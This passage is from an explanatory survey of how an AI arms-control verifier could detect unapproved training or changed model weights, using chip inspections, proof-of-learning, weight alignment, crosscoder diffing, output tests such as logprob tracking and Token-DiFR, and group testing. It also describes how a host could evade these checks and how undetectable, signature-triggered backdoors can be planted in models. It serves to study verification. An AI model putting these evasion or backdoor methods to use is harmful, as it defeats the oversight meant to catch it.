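Five inspections a month would therefore be enough. Smaller runs are much harder to catch. A run the size of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, would take only 10 H100 chips for a year, and finding it among 100,000 chips would require about 24,300 inspections a year. The guarantee also covers only runs that use at least twice the permitted computation, because a snapshot taken before a run passes the limit does not show a violation.

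For runs of about 10²⁵ FLOP, Shavit estimates that roughly 232 inspectors could monitor 10 million chips worldwide if each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year. The International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 active inspectors in 2021.

Many chips already sold lack the security features that the system needs. Chips also do other work, such as climate modelling, and in 2023 Shavit knew of no straightforward way to distinguish this work from training, so some chips would have to be exempt. The power measurements tested in the later experiments reduce this problem when nobody disguises the work. Scher and Thiergart rate the feasibility of logging weights on chips as medium and expect it to take one to five years.

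### Checking a training history

A host could invent a harmless history that ends in the recorded weights. In *Proof-of-Learning*, Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) studied a similar problem, in which a model's owner has to prove that it trained the model and did not steal it. The owner saves checkpoints during training. The verifier picks some pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, repeats the training from the earlier to the later one in each pair, and measures how far its result is from the later checkpoint.

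The two results rarely agree exactly, because chips round their results and different chips add numbers in different orders. With three significant digits, adding 1.00 + 0.004 + 0.004 from left to right gives 1.00, since each sum rounds down, but adding the two small numbers first gives 1.01. These differences grow over many steps, so the verifier has to accept some distance between the results.

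That tolerance also makes forgery easier. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022) concludes that the method does not withstand forgery and that nobody can build a provably robust version without a better understanding of how training works. This conclusion carries more weight because all the method's inventors contributed to the paper. An arms-control verifier would face a stronger opponent than a model thief, since the host knows the true history and may be willing to spend more on a forgery than on the original training.

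*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) makes forgery harder by requiring the host to derive its random seed from a hash of the training data. The seed determines the initial weights and the order of the data during training. If the host later declares data that differ by a single bit, the order changes completely and no longer matches the checkpoints.

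A verifier can use the fact that a model is slightly better at predicting text it has just trained on. A text's memorisation score is the model's average error on texts it has not seen, minus its error on that text. If these errors are 3.2 and 3.0, the score is 0.2. If the score rises from 0 to 0.2 between two checkpoints, the host probably trained the model on that text between them. Invented checkpoints lack these jumps. Running these tests on a 1% sample of the data takes 1.3% as much compute as the training run.

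In experiments on language models with up to 1 billion weights, these methods, together with some retraining, detected the known attacks on proof-of-learning. They would not detect a modest amount of undeclared data added in a few places, or small changes to the weights. Such changes can be enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. The methods also do not work for reinforcement learning, where the training data do not exist in advance. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) notes that Choi and colleagues tested attacks only one at a time.

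If both sides could repeat the training exactly, comparing hashes would be enough. Srivastava and colleagues made training exactly repeatable by calculating with more digits than the model needs and then rounding. When a result lay near the boundary between rounding up and rounding down, the first computer recorded which way it rounded, and the second rounded the same way. Three types of Nvidia chip then produced identical weights for an image network with 23 million weights and a language model with 117 million.

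A Merkle tree whose leaves are training checkpoints, rather than parts of a file, can locate the first point at which two training runs differ. With 1,024 checkpoints, the search takes 10 levels. *Verde* (2025) uses a similar search to settle disputes between companies that have performed the same training, and guarantees that the correct result is accepted if at least one of them is honest. Using this method to verify an AI agreement would require someone other than the host to repeat the whole run.

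Checking single training steps may take less compute. *PoTS* (2025) checks a step of language model training in a third of the time the step takes, and is intended to detect a backdoor as soon as it enters the training. Full cryptographic proofs of training are still far too slow. Liang and colleagues cite a system that needs about 15 minutes per step for a small image network. At that speed, proving the 18,000 steps in Choi and colleagues' main test would take about half a year.

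### Why subtracting two weight files can mislead

Even if a verifier can read both copies of a model, subtracting one set of weights from the other may not show how much the model has changed, because two models that do exactly the same thing can have very different weights.

Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two hidden units, u and v, which calculate values between the inputs and the output:

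u = max(0, x₁ + 2x₂)

v = max(0, 4x₁ − x₂)

output = 3u + 5v

For inputs of 2 and 1, u is 4, v is 7 and the output is 47. Suppose the host swaps the two units in the file, along with their output weights. The network adds the same two terms in the opposite order, so its output is the same for every input. But all six weights in the file differ from the baseline.

| | Weights into first unit | Weights into second unit | Output weights |
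|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1, 2 | 4, −1 | 3, 5 |
| After the swap | 4, −1 | 1, 2 | 5, 3 |
| Difference | 3, −3 | −3, 3 | 2, −2 |

The size of this difference is the square root of the sum of the squares, √44, or about 6.6. If the host had instead changed only the last baseline weight from 5 to 6, the size of the difference would be 1, but the output would rise from 47 to 54.

For any layer, one can write the swap with a matrix P that reorders the hidden units. If W and b are the weights and constants that feed the units, and V contains the weights that lead out of them, the function stays the same when

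W′ = PW, b′ = Pb, V′ = VPᵀ

The units in a layer of width h can be ordered in h! = h × (h − 1) × … × 1 ways. That is 2 for two units, 3,628,800 for 10 and about 10¹¹⁶⁶ for 512. The total for a network is the product of the numbers for its layers. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) gives a total of 10⁵⁵¹⁰⁹ for ResNet50, a common image network.

Wang tested how shuffling hidden units affects a comparison of weights, using one block of a language model, a group of layers that includes 8,960 hidden units. Wang measured cosine similarity, which is 1 if two lists of weights are proportional and close to 0 if they are unrelated. The similarity between the model before and after post-training was about 1.000. It fell to 0.002 when Wang shuffled the hidden units of the earlier model, although the block still computed the same function.

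Rescaling has a similar effect. In the small network, the host could double the weights into u and halve u's output weight from 3 to 1.5 without changing the network's outputs.

The similarity stayed so high that ordinary post-training evidently does not shuffle the units. A verifier can therefore usually subtract an approved model's weights from those of its retrained successor without first aligning their units. But a host could deliberately shuffle the units, without reducing performance, to hide a small change among billions of meaningless differences.

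### Matching the hidden units

To undo a shuffle, software has to match each unit in one copy to its counterpart in the other. Git Re-Basin can do this by comparing weights. In the small network, the baseline units have the weights (1, 2, 3) and (4, −1, 5), counting both incoming and outgoing ones. The later copy lists the same units in reverse order. To score a pair, the software multiplies the corresponding weights and adds the products. Pairing the units in file order gives a total of 17 + 17 = 34, and pairing them crosswise gives 14 + 42 = 56, so the software correctly chooses the crosswise pairing. It has to compare totals because the first baseline unit scores higher with the wrong partner (17) than with the right one (14).

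In a deep network, the best order for one layer's units depends on the order of the units in neighbouring layers. Ainsworth and colleagues prove that finding the best order for all layers at once is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves it quickly in every case. Git Re-Basin therefore reorders one layer at a time until it finds no further improvement. This takes seconds to a few minutes but may not find the best solution.

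An alternative is to run both models on the same inputs and pair the units that respond alike. The software can then match the units in each layer separately, but it needs suitable data. Ainsworth and colleagues also trained a program to find the order of the units, which worked best but required far more computation.

Software can easily match a shuffled copy to the original if the weights are otherwise unchanged. It pairs the units of the first layer exactly, restores their order and moves on to the next layer. After light retraining the pairs no longer match exactly, but Wang's similarities suggest that they would remain recognisable.

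Separately trained models are harder to align because they may have no true pairing. Ainsworth and colleagues judge an alignment by mixing the two sets of weights in different proportions and checking whether the mixtures perform as well as the originals. This worked for some image networks, but the team also constructed a case in which no reordering works. *Mode Combinability* (2023) notes that the original successes came from networks that used one way of normalising values between layers and had to be 16 or 32 times the usual width. Later work extended the method to other kinds of normalisation.

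The weights of transformers, the networks behind current language models, can be changed in ways other than reordering without affecting the output. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) aligns the hidden units and the attention heads, which determine how much each word draws on others. It also looks for a rotation of the residual stream, the list of numbers that passes from layer to layer. A rotation can turn the pair (3, 4) into (5, 0), and the model's output stays the same if every layer that uses the list compensates. Rotations are harder to undo than shuffles because they mix the weights, so the original values need not appear anywhere in the new file. *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release* (2025) uses alignment to transfer earlier retraining to a new version of a model, again working through the layers one at a time.

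Aligning weights serves the same purpose as aligning satellite images. In an image, neighbouring pixels move together, so matching a few road junctions is enough to position everything between them. Hidden units move independently, so the new position of one does not help locate the next. Unlike aligning images, reordering units needs no resampling and so causes no blur. If it reduces every difference to zero, the alignment is certainly correct. Images cannot be checked this way because noise always leaves some differences between them. Separately trained models may have no correct alignment, unlike two images of a site, which show the same ground.

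### Where a model changed

Once the weights are aligned, the verifier can measure the change in each tensor relative to its original size:

relative change = ‖W_new − W_old‖ / ‖W_old‖

The double bars stand for the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Wang averaged this figure over the tensors in each block. In the eight models tested, post-training changed the weights by an average of 0.6% (Mistral-7B) to 15.6% (Llama-3.2-1B), and the cosine similarity stayed above 0.99. Four models retrained much more extensively, on code or mathematics, had similarities of only 0.52 to 0.75. The size of the difference can therefore help to distinguish light from heavy retraining, though all four heavily retrained models came from the Qwen2.5 family.

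The figures are less useful for localisation, because post-training changes all parts of a model by similar amounts. In Llama-3.1-8B, every block changed by 4 to 5%. Changes of similar size can still have very different effects. Wang gradually replaced the new weights of one block with the old ones, kept the rest of the model fixed, and measured how well it predicted text. In four models, no block made a noticeable difference. In Llama-3.2-1B, post-training had changed the weights of all 16 blocks by 12 to 17%. Mixing in the old weights of the middle blocks had little effect, but doing so in the last block raised the error by up to 2.76 on a logarithmic scale. At that maximum, the model on average gave the correct next word or word fragment about a sixteenth of its previous probability.

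The structure of a difference can also show how the host retrained the model. A cheap and common method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), does not adjust every weight in a tensor independently. For a tensor with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it might learn one table of 4,096 × 8 numbers and another of 8 × 4,096, and add their product to the original weights. This takes 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. A smaller example is the difference

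| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Row 2 | 3 | 6 |

The second column is twice the first, so the table is the product of a column (2, 3) and a row (1, 2), which means it has rank 1. The row shows which combination of incoming values triggers the change, and the column shows what the change adds to the result.

If the differences between two copies have a rank of about 8 in some tensors and are zero in the others, the host probably used LoRA on the tensors that changed. Rounding adds small errors, so the verifier looks for a few strong patterns above a weak background. Shuffling the units hides these patterns until the verifier realigns the copies. A host could also hide them by adding a little random noise to every weight.

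### Comparing what two models represent

A map of changed weights does not reveal what the model has learned. To look for this, model diffing compares the values that two models calculate internally when they process the same text. According to *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026), researchers have used it to study models that misbehave widely after training on one narrow task, and "sleeper agents", which behave normally until a trigger appears.

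A crosscoder is an additional network that learns to describe the internal values of both models with one list of features. A feature might respond to text about chemistry. If it is strong in the later model and absent from the earlier one, the retraining may have introduced it. The crosscoder learns a separate mapping for each model, so the order of the hidden units does not matter and the two models can have different architectures.

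Standard crosscoders tend to find features that both models share and to overlook those that only one has. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* reports better results when the crosscoder reserves some features for each model. This version works best for finding large, stable differences between separately trained models. According to *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026), which proposes a more sensitive method, existing crosscoders can miss the subtle changes caused by retraining on a narrow task. This is a serious weakness for a verifier because a host that wanted to add one forbidden skill to an approved model would probably retrain it narrowly. Finding no new feature is therefore weak evidence that the host has added nothing.

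## Detecting changed weights from a model's outputs

A verifier who can't read the weights can still send questions to a model and compare its answers with earlier ones. Many hosts sell access to their models through an application programming interface (API), so anyone with an account can run this test without visiting a data centre. The test is difficult because an unchanged model rarely gives exactly the same answer twice.

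### Why an unchanged model gives different answers

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. It calculates a score, called a logit, for every possible next token and converts the scores into probabilities. If zᵢ is the logit of token i and T is a setting called the temperature, the probability of choosing that token is

P(i) = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σ exp(zⱼ/T)

Suppose only two tokens are possible, with logits of 2 and 1. At a temperature of 1, the model chooses the first token 73% of the time. At 0.1 it does so 99.995% of the time, and at zero the software always takes the token with the highest logit. Some of the variation between answers is therefore deliberate, and setting the temperature to zero removes that part.

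The rest comes from small differences in the logits. As in repeated training runs, rounding makes the result depend on the order in which a chip adds numbers. A server processes many customers' requests in batches, and the size of the batch can change that order. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company that Willison (2025) quotes on his blog, considers changes in server load the main reason identical requests get different answers. Differences in chip type and software add further variation.

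When two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny difference in the logits can reverse their order and change the rest of the answer. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a large Chinese model gave 80 different answers to the same request, sent 1,000 times at temperature zero.

Special software can make a model's answers exactly repeatable as long as the hardware and the rest of the software stay fixed. A verifier could then treat any difference in the answers as a sign that the weights had changed. But commercial hosts often run one model on several types of chip, so in practice the verifier has to test whether two sets of answers differ more than two sets from the same model normally would.

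### Comparing samples of text

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare two collections of answers to the same prompts. The collections can come from one API on two dates, or from an API and a trusted copy of the model. For each pair of answers to a prompt, the test counts the positions at which both have the same token. It then calculates

D = average matches within set 1 + average matches within set 2 − 2 × average matches between the sets

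If two answers from the same set match at 6 of 50 positions on average, but two answers from different sets match at only 4, then D is 6 + 6 − (2 × 4) = 4. If both sets came from the same model, answers from different sets would also match at about 6 positions on average, and D would be close to zero.

Gao and colleagues ran the test with 25 prompts and an average of 10 answers to each. At a false alarm rate of 5%, its median detection rate across the changes they tried was 77.4%. These changes included rounding the weights to fewer bits and adding a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that marks text as machine-written. The test was much worse at telling 16-bit from 32-bit arithmetic.

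They also retrained a model on computer code and tested it by having it continue Wikipedia articles. After 42 training steps, the test detected the retraining more than half the time. Retraining on one subject can therefore show up in outputs about another, so a verifier doesn't have to guess what the host has taught the model.

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints, which are services that each offer one model from one provider. The providers said that each endpoint served one of four Llama models, whose weights Meta has published. They found that the outputs of 11 endpoints differed from those of the published weights, and each audit cost less than $1. One provider's version of a small Llama model was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model. The test could not establish whether the provider had changed the weights or only how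 it ran them.

Two different models can have a distance of zero. Suppose one model answers either "yes yes" or "no no", each half the time, and another answers either "yes no" or "no yes", also each half the time. The two models never give the same answer. But two answers from the same model match at one position on average, and so do two answers from different models, so D is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. This happens because the count compares each position separately and ignores which words occur together.

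### Tracking log probabilities

The tokens a model chooses give less information about its calculations than the probabilities it assigns to them. If the probability of a token rises from 50% to 51%, a verifier who sees only the chosen tokens needs about 54,000 answers on each of the two dates compared to detect the rise with 5% rates of false alarms and missed changes. A verifier who can see the probability may need only a few answers.

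Some APIs return log probabilities (logprobs) for the 5 to 20 most likely tokens along with the answer. A logprob is the natural logarithm of a probability at temperature 1, so a probability of 50% has a logprob of −0.69. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) use logprobs to test whether a model has changed. They send the single letter "x", request one token in reply and record the logprobs. In their main tests, they did this 10 times for each of the two models they were comparing.

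They then average the logprobs of each token separately for the two sets of replies. If a token is missing from a reply, they use the lowest logprob in that reply, since the true value can't be higher. The test statistic is the average difference:

S = (1/m) × Σ |āᵢ − b̄ᵢ|

Here m is the number of different tokens that appeared in any reply, and āᵢ and b̄ᵢ are the average logprobs of token i in the first and second sets.

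The table shows an invented example with two tokens and three replies on each date.

| | Logprob of "The" | Logprob of "It" |
|---|---|---|
| March, reply 1 | −0.48 | −1.22 |
| March, reply 2 | −0.50 | −1.20 |
| March, reply 3 | −0.52 | −1.18 |
| **March average** | −0.50 | −1.20 |
| April, reply 1 | −0.58 | −1.07 |
| April, reply 2 | −0.60 | −1.05 |
| April, reply 3 | −0.62 | −1.03 |
| **April average** | −0.60 | −1.05 |
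| **Difference** | 0.10 | 0.15 |

S is (0.10 + 0.15)/2, or 0.125. To judge whether that is large, the verifier uses a permutation test. If the model hasn't changed, the "March" and "April" labels are arbitrary, so shuffling them should often produce an S just as large. One such shuffle, which swaps the third March reply with the first April reply, lowers S to 0.068.

Six replies can be divided into two groups of three in 20 ways. Only the true division and its mirror image, with March and April exchanged, give the observed S of 0.125. The p-value is the share of divisions that give at least the observed S, so here it is 2/20, or 10%. Three replies per date cannot give a lower p-value, however much the model has changed. With 10 per date there are 184,756 divisions, so the p-value can fall to about 1 in 92,000. Software tries a random selection of these divisions instead of all of them.

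### How small a change logprobs can reveal

Chauvin and colleagues built a benchmark called TinyChange from five open models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights. They made 58 variants of each, 290 in all, by retraining the model, adding random noise to its weights or setting some weights to zero. The smallest retraining used a single example. They also mixed their requests with simulated traffic from other users to reproduce the normal variation in the logits.

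They scored each method by the area under the curve (AUC). The curve plots the share of real changes a method detects against its false alarm rate, as the alarm threshold varies. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The AUC also equals the chance that a randomly chosen comparison with a real change scores higher than a randomly chosen one without. Suppose three comparisons without a change have scores of 1, 2 and 4, and three with a change have scores of 3, 5 and 6. The comparison with a change scores higher in eight of the nine pairings, so the AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89.

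Chauvin and colleagues compared logprob tracking with Model Equality Testing and with a quiz of 100 algebra questions. The costs below are for one reply to each prompt every hour for a year, at OpenAI's prices for GPT-4.1.

| Method | AUC | 95% interval | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logprob tracking | 0.915 | 0.864–0.958 | $0.14 |
| Algebra quiz | 0.878 | 0.802–0.944 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | 0.612–0.731 | $146 |

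The overall lead over the quiz is small and the intervals overlap, but the costs differ by a factor of more than 1,000. At one reply an hour, a fresh set of 10 takes 10 hours. A verifier who wanted a full new set every hour would pay about $1.40 a year, which is still negligible.

Logprob tracking was much better at detecting some kinds of change. It had an AUC of at least 0.9 when only about a thousandth of the weights were set to zero, whereas Model Equality Testing reached that level only when half of them were. Longer prompts hardly helped, as the longest one tried (33 tokens) raised the AUC by about one percentage point compared with the prompt "x".

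All three methods had difficulty detecting LoRA, a form of retraining that needs fewer computing resources. Chauvin and colleagues attribute this to how little LoRA changed the weights. In the smallest model, one step of LoRA moved the weights about 3,000 times less than one step of ordinary retraining, and 256 steps of LoRA moved them about as far as a single ordinary step. The benchmark used the same very low learning rate for both, so a host that trained with LoRA at a higher rate would be easier to catch. A host could avoid detection by keeping the rate low, but the model would then learn less from each example.

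### Watching live services

Chauvin and colleagues also queried 189 endpoints from 10 providers every hour for more than four months. They compared each day's 24 replies with the previous day's, and reported a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year of monitoring.

The high threshold made false alarms from ordinary variation unlikely, but it also made the live test much less sensitive than the benchmark. A difference of 1.0 in a logprob means the token's probability has changed by a factor of 2.7. The live test found no suspected changes on OpenAI's 19 endpoints, but this rules out only large and sudden changes in the replies to "x".

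No provider confirmed any of the changes. Chauvin and colleagues contacted four providers about the earlier changes. xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius AI declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. On one endpoint, the tokens changed but their probabilities stayed the same. This was probably a superficial change in how the software converts numbers to text, which would be a false alarm for a verifier looking for changed weights.

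The method works only if the host returns logprobs, and only 23% of the endpoints that responded on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers, did so. A host can also stop returning them or make the test more expensive. In September 2025, for example, OpenAI set a minimum of 16 output tokens for GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which ruled out one-token requests there. An agreement could require hosts to return logprobs.

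### Prompts on which two words are tied

If the host returns only text, the verifier can look for prompts to which the model has two equally likely replies. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) calls these border inputs and shows that, at low sampling temperatures, the replies to them are extremely sensitive to changes in the model.

When a model chooses between two tokens, the probability of the first is 1 / (1 + exp(−g/T)), where g is the gap between their logits and T is the temperature. If the tokens are tied, g is zero and the model chooses each half the time. Suppose retraining raises g to 0.01. The first token's probability rises from 50% to only 50.25% at a temperature of 1, but to 99.995% at a temperature of 0.001. If the gap had been 1 before retraining, the model would already have chosen the first token every time at the low temperature,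 and a change of 0.01 would have had no visible effect.

The general result describes a signal-to-noise ratio. The signal is the effect of the new weights on the probabilities, and the noise comes from random sampling. As the temperature approaches zero, the ratio falls to zero if a single token has the highest logit, and grows without limit if two or more tokens tie for the highest. The proof assumes that the change in the weights is very small, and it excludes a few special directions of change that leave the tie intact. It doesn't depend on the particular weights, so the verifier can use the result on a model it knows nothing about.

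Exact ties should almost never occur in theory, but rounding and the normal variation in the logits create many near-ties in practice. To find them, the software sends short random prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps those whose replies differ as border inputs. It then collects 50 baseline replies to each border input. At every later check, it sends five border inputs three times each.

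The method averages the change in token frequencies across the five prompts, because three replies are too few to judge a single prompt. If two tokens are still equally likely, all three replies to a prompt will agree a quarter of the time. Raising an alarm whenever any of the five prompts produced three identical replies would therefore give a false alarm in 76% of checks on an unchanged model (1 − 0.75⁵). All five prompts would produce three identical replies in only 1 in 1,024 such checks.

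On a similar benchmark with nine models, this method reached an AUC of 0.90, with hourly checks costing $2.20 a year. The next-best method that used only words had an AUC of 0.61 at that price and reached 0.88 only at $67 a year. After a single step of ordinary retraining, the AUC was still 0.87.

Chauvin and colleagues found at least one border input on 78% of 131 live endpoints. A border input for one model is hardly more likely than any other prompt to be one for a different model, so the verifier has to search again after each approved change.

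They also monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found eight changes. Together AI's public log confirmed one of them, a redirection from one Mistral model to a newer, larger one. This confirmation is better evidence than the logprob study could offer, though one case doesn't establish an error rate. They counted a change only if the difference was low for at least four days and then high for at least four, so they would have missed a model swap that lasted only a weekend.

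### Recomputing answers from declared weights

Tracking a model's answers over time can't expose a host that was already using the wrong model when the tracking began. A verifier with a trusted copy of the declared weights can detect this by repeating the calculation. Karvonen and colleagues do this with a method called Token-DiFR.

Most software for running language models chooses a token by adding a random number, multiplied by the temperature, to each logit and taking the highest total. A starting number called the seed determines all the random numbers. A verifier who has the weights, the seed and the code for choosing tokens can therefore work out which token the host should have reported. The score for each token is

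d = highest total − total of the token that the host reported

Suppose two tokens have logits of 2.0 and 1.5, the temperature is 1 and the seed gives random numbers of 0.1 and 0.9. The totals are 2.1 and 2.4, so the correct choice is the second token. d is 0 if the host reports that token and 0.3 if it reports the first. Ordinary rounding reverses the choice only when the totals are almost equal, so an honest host has few mismatches and most of them are small. In the tests, more than 98% of tokens from honest hosts matched exactly.

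The verifier averages d over many tokens and compares the result with a threshold set from honest runs on trusted hardware. Checking an answer takes less computing time than producing it, because the verifier can feed the whole text into the model at once. A fixed seed almost completely determines the right answer, so the verifier doesn't have to compare many possible answers, as it would with Model Equality Testing and similar methods.

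Karvonen and colleagues tested the method on three models with 8 to 30 billion weights. The table gives results for the largest, which showed the most variation between honest hosts. One change rounds the weights to 4 bits. A subtler one keeps the weights the same but rounds the values the model stores about the preceding text to 8 bits. The columns marked "strict" cover only false alarm rates below 1%, and a score of 0.5 still means guessing.

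| Tokens checked | 4-bit weights, AUC | 4-bit weights, strict | 8-bit memory, AUC | 8-bit memory, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.978 | 0.792 | 0.832 | 0.537 |
| 300 | 0.999 | 0.977 | 0.922 | 0.587 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.979 | 0.718 |
| 3,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.930 |
| 10,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The strict columns are more relevant to an agreement in which false accusations would do serious harm. With 1,000 tokens, the overall AUC for the 8-bit memory is high, at 0.979, but the strict figure is 0.718, which means the method would miss many cases at a low false alarm rate. Methods with the same overall AUC can therefore perform very differently at the threshold a verifier would use.

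With the standard score, the method failed to detect a rise in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 in this model, even with 10,000 tokens. It succeeded with a few thousand tokens when the verifier used the same type of chip and software as the host. None of the main tests involved retrained weights. Light retraining may change a model's answers less than 4-bit rounding does, so a verifier can't use these figures to work out how many tokens it would need to detect such retraining.

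The seed also makes cheating harder. A simpler check measures how likely each reported token was according to the declared weights, without using the seed. Karvonen and colleagues defeated it by adjusting the temperature of a rounded model until its average score matched that of the original. The simpler check then did barely better than guessing, while Token-DiFR remained accurate.

A second version, Activation-DiFR, compares a compressed copy of the values the model calculates internally. It detects 4-bit rounding with an AUC above 0.999 from two tokens. But it proves only that someone ran the declared model on the text, and the host could have written that text with another model first. Karvonen and colleagues point out that this would take as much computation as honest service, so a company trying to save money would have no reason to do it. The expense would not deter a host that wanted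 to use a forbidden model and was willing to pay to run both.

Both versions require the verifier to have the weights, which a host may refuse to hand over. The check could then run on isolated computers that both sides trust, as in Cankaya's proposal for sampling a data centre's network traffic. Anyone can already run the check on open models at temperature zero, which needs no seed. Karvonen and colleagues did this for five providers of a small Llama model in November 2025. Two of the three providers with the highest scores used an older template for formatting the conversation, which probably explains much of the difference. A host could cheat by using the correct model only for requests at temperature zero.

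### What an output test leaves open

Any lasting change in the software or hardware can alter a model's outputs. Chauvin and colleagues deliberately do not try to distinguish such changes from new weights, because their users care about both. In three incidents in 2025, someone altered the system prompt (the standing instructions given to a model before each conversation) of xAI's chatbot Grok on the social network X. An output test could have flagged these changes even though they involved no new weights. A verifier could reduce such false alarms by testing a reference server whose hardware, software and system prompt stay fixed, but the host could then keep the approved model on that server and run a different one elsewhere.

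The tests also don't show which weights changed. A reply contains at most 20 logprobs, while the model has billions of weights, and many different alterations could produce the same shift. To find the altered layer, the verifier needs both copies of the weights or block hashes of both. However, shuffling the hidden units hardly affects an output test, though it makes two weight files hard to compare.

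A fixed query such as "x" is easy to recognise. The host could send it to the old model and everything else to the new one, or store the old logprobs and replay them. The verifier can instead use a changing set of ordinary-looking prompts, which costs slightly more. The verifier needs a baseline reply to each prompt and must keep the unused prompts secret, as with the challenges for a radio fingerprint.

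Even unrecognised queries cover only a small part of what a model can do. Ordinary retraining tends to affect answers on every subject, which is why one-letter prompts work so well. But a host could try to build a model that differs from the approved one only on rare inputs. If one prompt in a million triggers the difference, 1,000 random queries have a 0.1% chance of triggering it.

### Backdoors that no test can find

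Choosing better queries does not solve the problem in general. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove that a dishonest developer can add to any model a backdoor that nobody can find by querying the model.

The construction uses digital signatures, like those chips use to prove their identity, made with a secret key that only the developer holds. The altered model checks each input for a valid signature. If it finds one, it gives the output the developer chose. Otherwise, it gives the same output as the original model. To find an input on which the two models differ, the verifier would have to forge a signature. The result therefore assumes that forging signatures would take an unrealistic amount of computation, which much of internet security also assumes.

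A second result covers verifiers who can see everything, including the weights and the training data. It applies to a narrower class of models, which transform their inputs using randomly chosen numbers and learn only how to combine the results. The developer follows the prescribed training method on the prescribed data but tampers with the random numbers to plant a backdoor. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody can distinguish the altered numbers from honestly chosen ones. Current language models are not in this class, so the proof does not show that a backdoor in one of them could go undetected in a full inspection of its weights.

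Despite both results, a verifier can still detect a backdoor added to an approved model if it can compare the weights in use with the approved ones. Adding the signature check changes the model, and a hash would reveal the change even though no query could. The comparison would miss a backdoor added before the baseline was recorded, just as chip counts would miss chips hidden before the first count.

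Recomputing real traffic can also catch a backdoor added after approval, because the verifier doesn't have to guess the trigger. Suppose the verifier uses the approved weights to recompute a random 1% of all replies, and a triggered reply differs enough for the test to detect. A few uses of the trigger would probably go unnoticed, but after 300 uses the chance that at least one is in the sample is about 95% (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). The sample has to come from a complete record of the traffic, since a host that chose which replies to hand over would leave out the triggered ones.

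## What an alarm without a location can establish

Many of the methods described so far reduce a whole room, site or model to one signal with a normal range. While the signal stays within that range, the verifier can reason that nothing relevant has changed, because any relevant change would have moved the signal out of it. This conclusion doesn't require a location because it covers every rack. When the signal leaves the range, the verifier can conclude only that something has changed somewhere or that the alarm is false, so every rack needs checking.

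### How well the reasoning holds for each method

The absence of an alarm is only as convincing as the assumption that a relevant change would have triggered one. Changing a stored file almost certainly changes its hash, but the chips may be running a different file. A mismatch reveals very little about what changed, since a format conversion and a complete retraining both change the hash.

A radio fingerprint of a closed store is also very sensitive, so an unchanged fingerprint is good evidence that nobody has disturbed the contents. But the experiment with the drums showed that an alarm doesn't reveal whether the contents were bumped or stolen.

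A steady power reading is much weaker evidence that no chips are missing. Suppose a site has 1,024 racks of 64 chips, and each chip uses 1.3 kW including its share of other equipment. A rack then draws 83 kW and the site about 85 MW. With a random metering error of 0.5%, the smallest change the verifier can reliably detect is about 2 MW, or 24 racks. The site could therefore lose several racks without triggering an alarm, and a host could hide a larger loss by running the remaining chips harder. An alarm, in turn, may mean only that the chips have switched from training to inference.

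If an output test raises no alarm, the verifier learns only about the kinds of prompt it tried, which may not include the trigger for a backdoor. New weights could cause an alarm, but so could a new system prompt or a different type of chip.

If a more sensitive signal stays quiet, that is stronger evidence that nothing has changed. But its alarms are less informative, because a signal that responds to almost any change also responds to harmless ones.

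### How many answers it takes to find the change

Group testing is the problem of finding a few changed items among many by testing them in groups. Here, each test covers a chosen group of racks, and the answer is yes if at least one of them has changed. *Group Testing on General Set-Systems* (2022) explains that one test yields at most one bit of information about which items are affected. T tests can therefore distinguish at most 2ᵀ possible sets of changed racks.

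If k of n racks have changed, the number of possible sets is

C(n, k) = n! / (k! × (n − k)!)

and the verifier needs at least log₂ C(n, k) answers to be certain of finding the right one. With 1,024 racks and one change, there are 1,024 possibilities, which is 2¹⁰, so the minimum is 10 answers. With two changed racks there are 523,776 possible pairs. Eighteen answers can distinguish only 262,144 of them, so the minimum is 19. With three changed racks it is 28.

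According to *The Capacity of Adaptive Group Testing* (2013), this limit applies whether the verifier plans all tests in advance or chooses each one after seeing the previous result. With too few answers, the chance of naming the right set falls exponentially. With five answers instead of 10, the best strategy has at most a 1 in 32 chance (2⁵/1,024) of finding a single changed rack among 1,024.

A whole-site alarm can show at most whether something at the site has changed, which doesn't narrow the search for a changed rack. If a rack has changed, the result is the same whichever rack it is, so all 1,024 possibilities remain. The alarm doesn't reveal the number of changed racks either. *Group Testing* (2019), a survey of the field, notes that finding this number without error takes at least log₂(n + 1) tests if nothing about it is known beforehand, which means at least 11 tests for 1,024 racks.

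The limit applies to yes-or-no answers, and a measurement can carry more information. A fall of 166 kW suggests that two racks have gone. But if the racks are identical, losing any two would lower the total by the same amount, so the size of the fall doesn't show which two.

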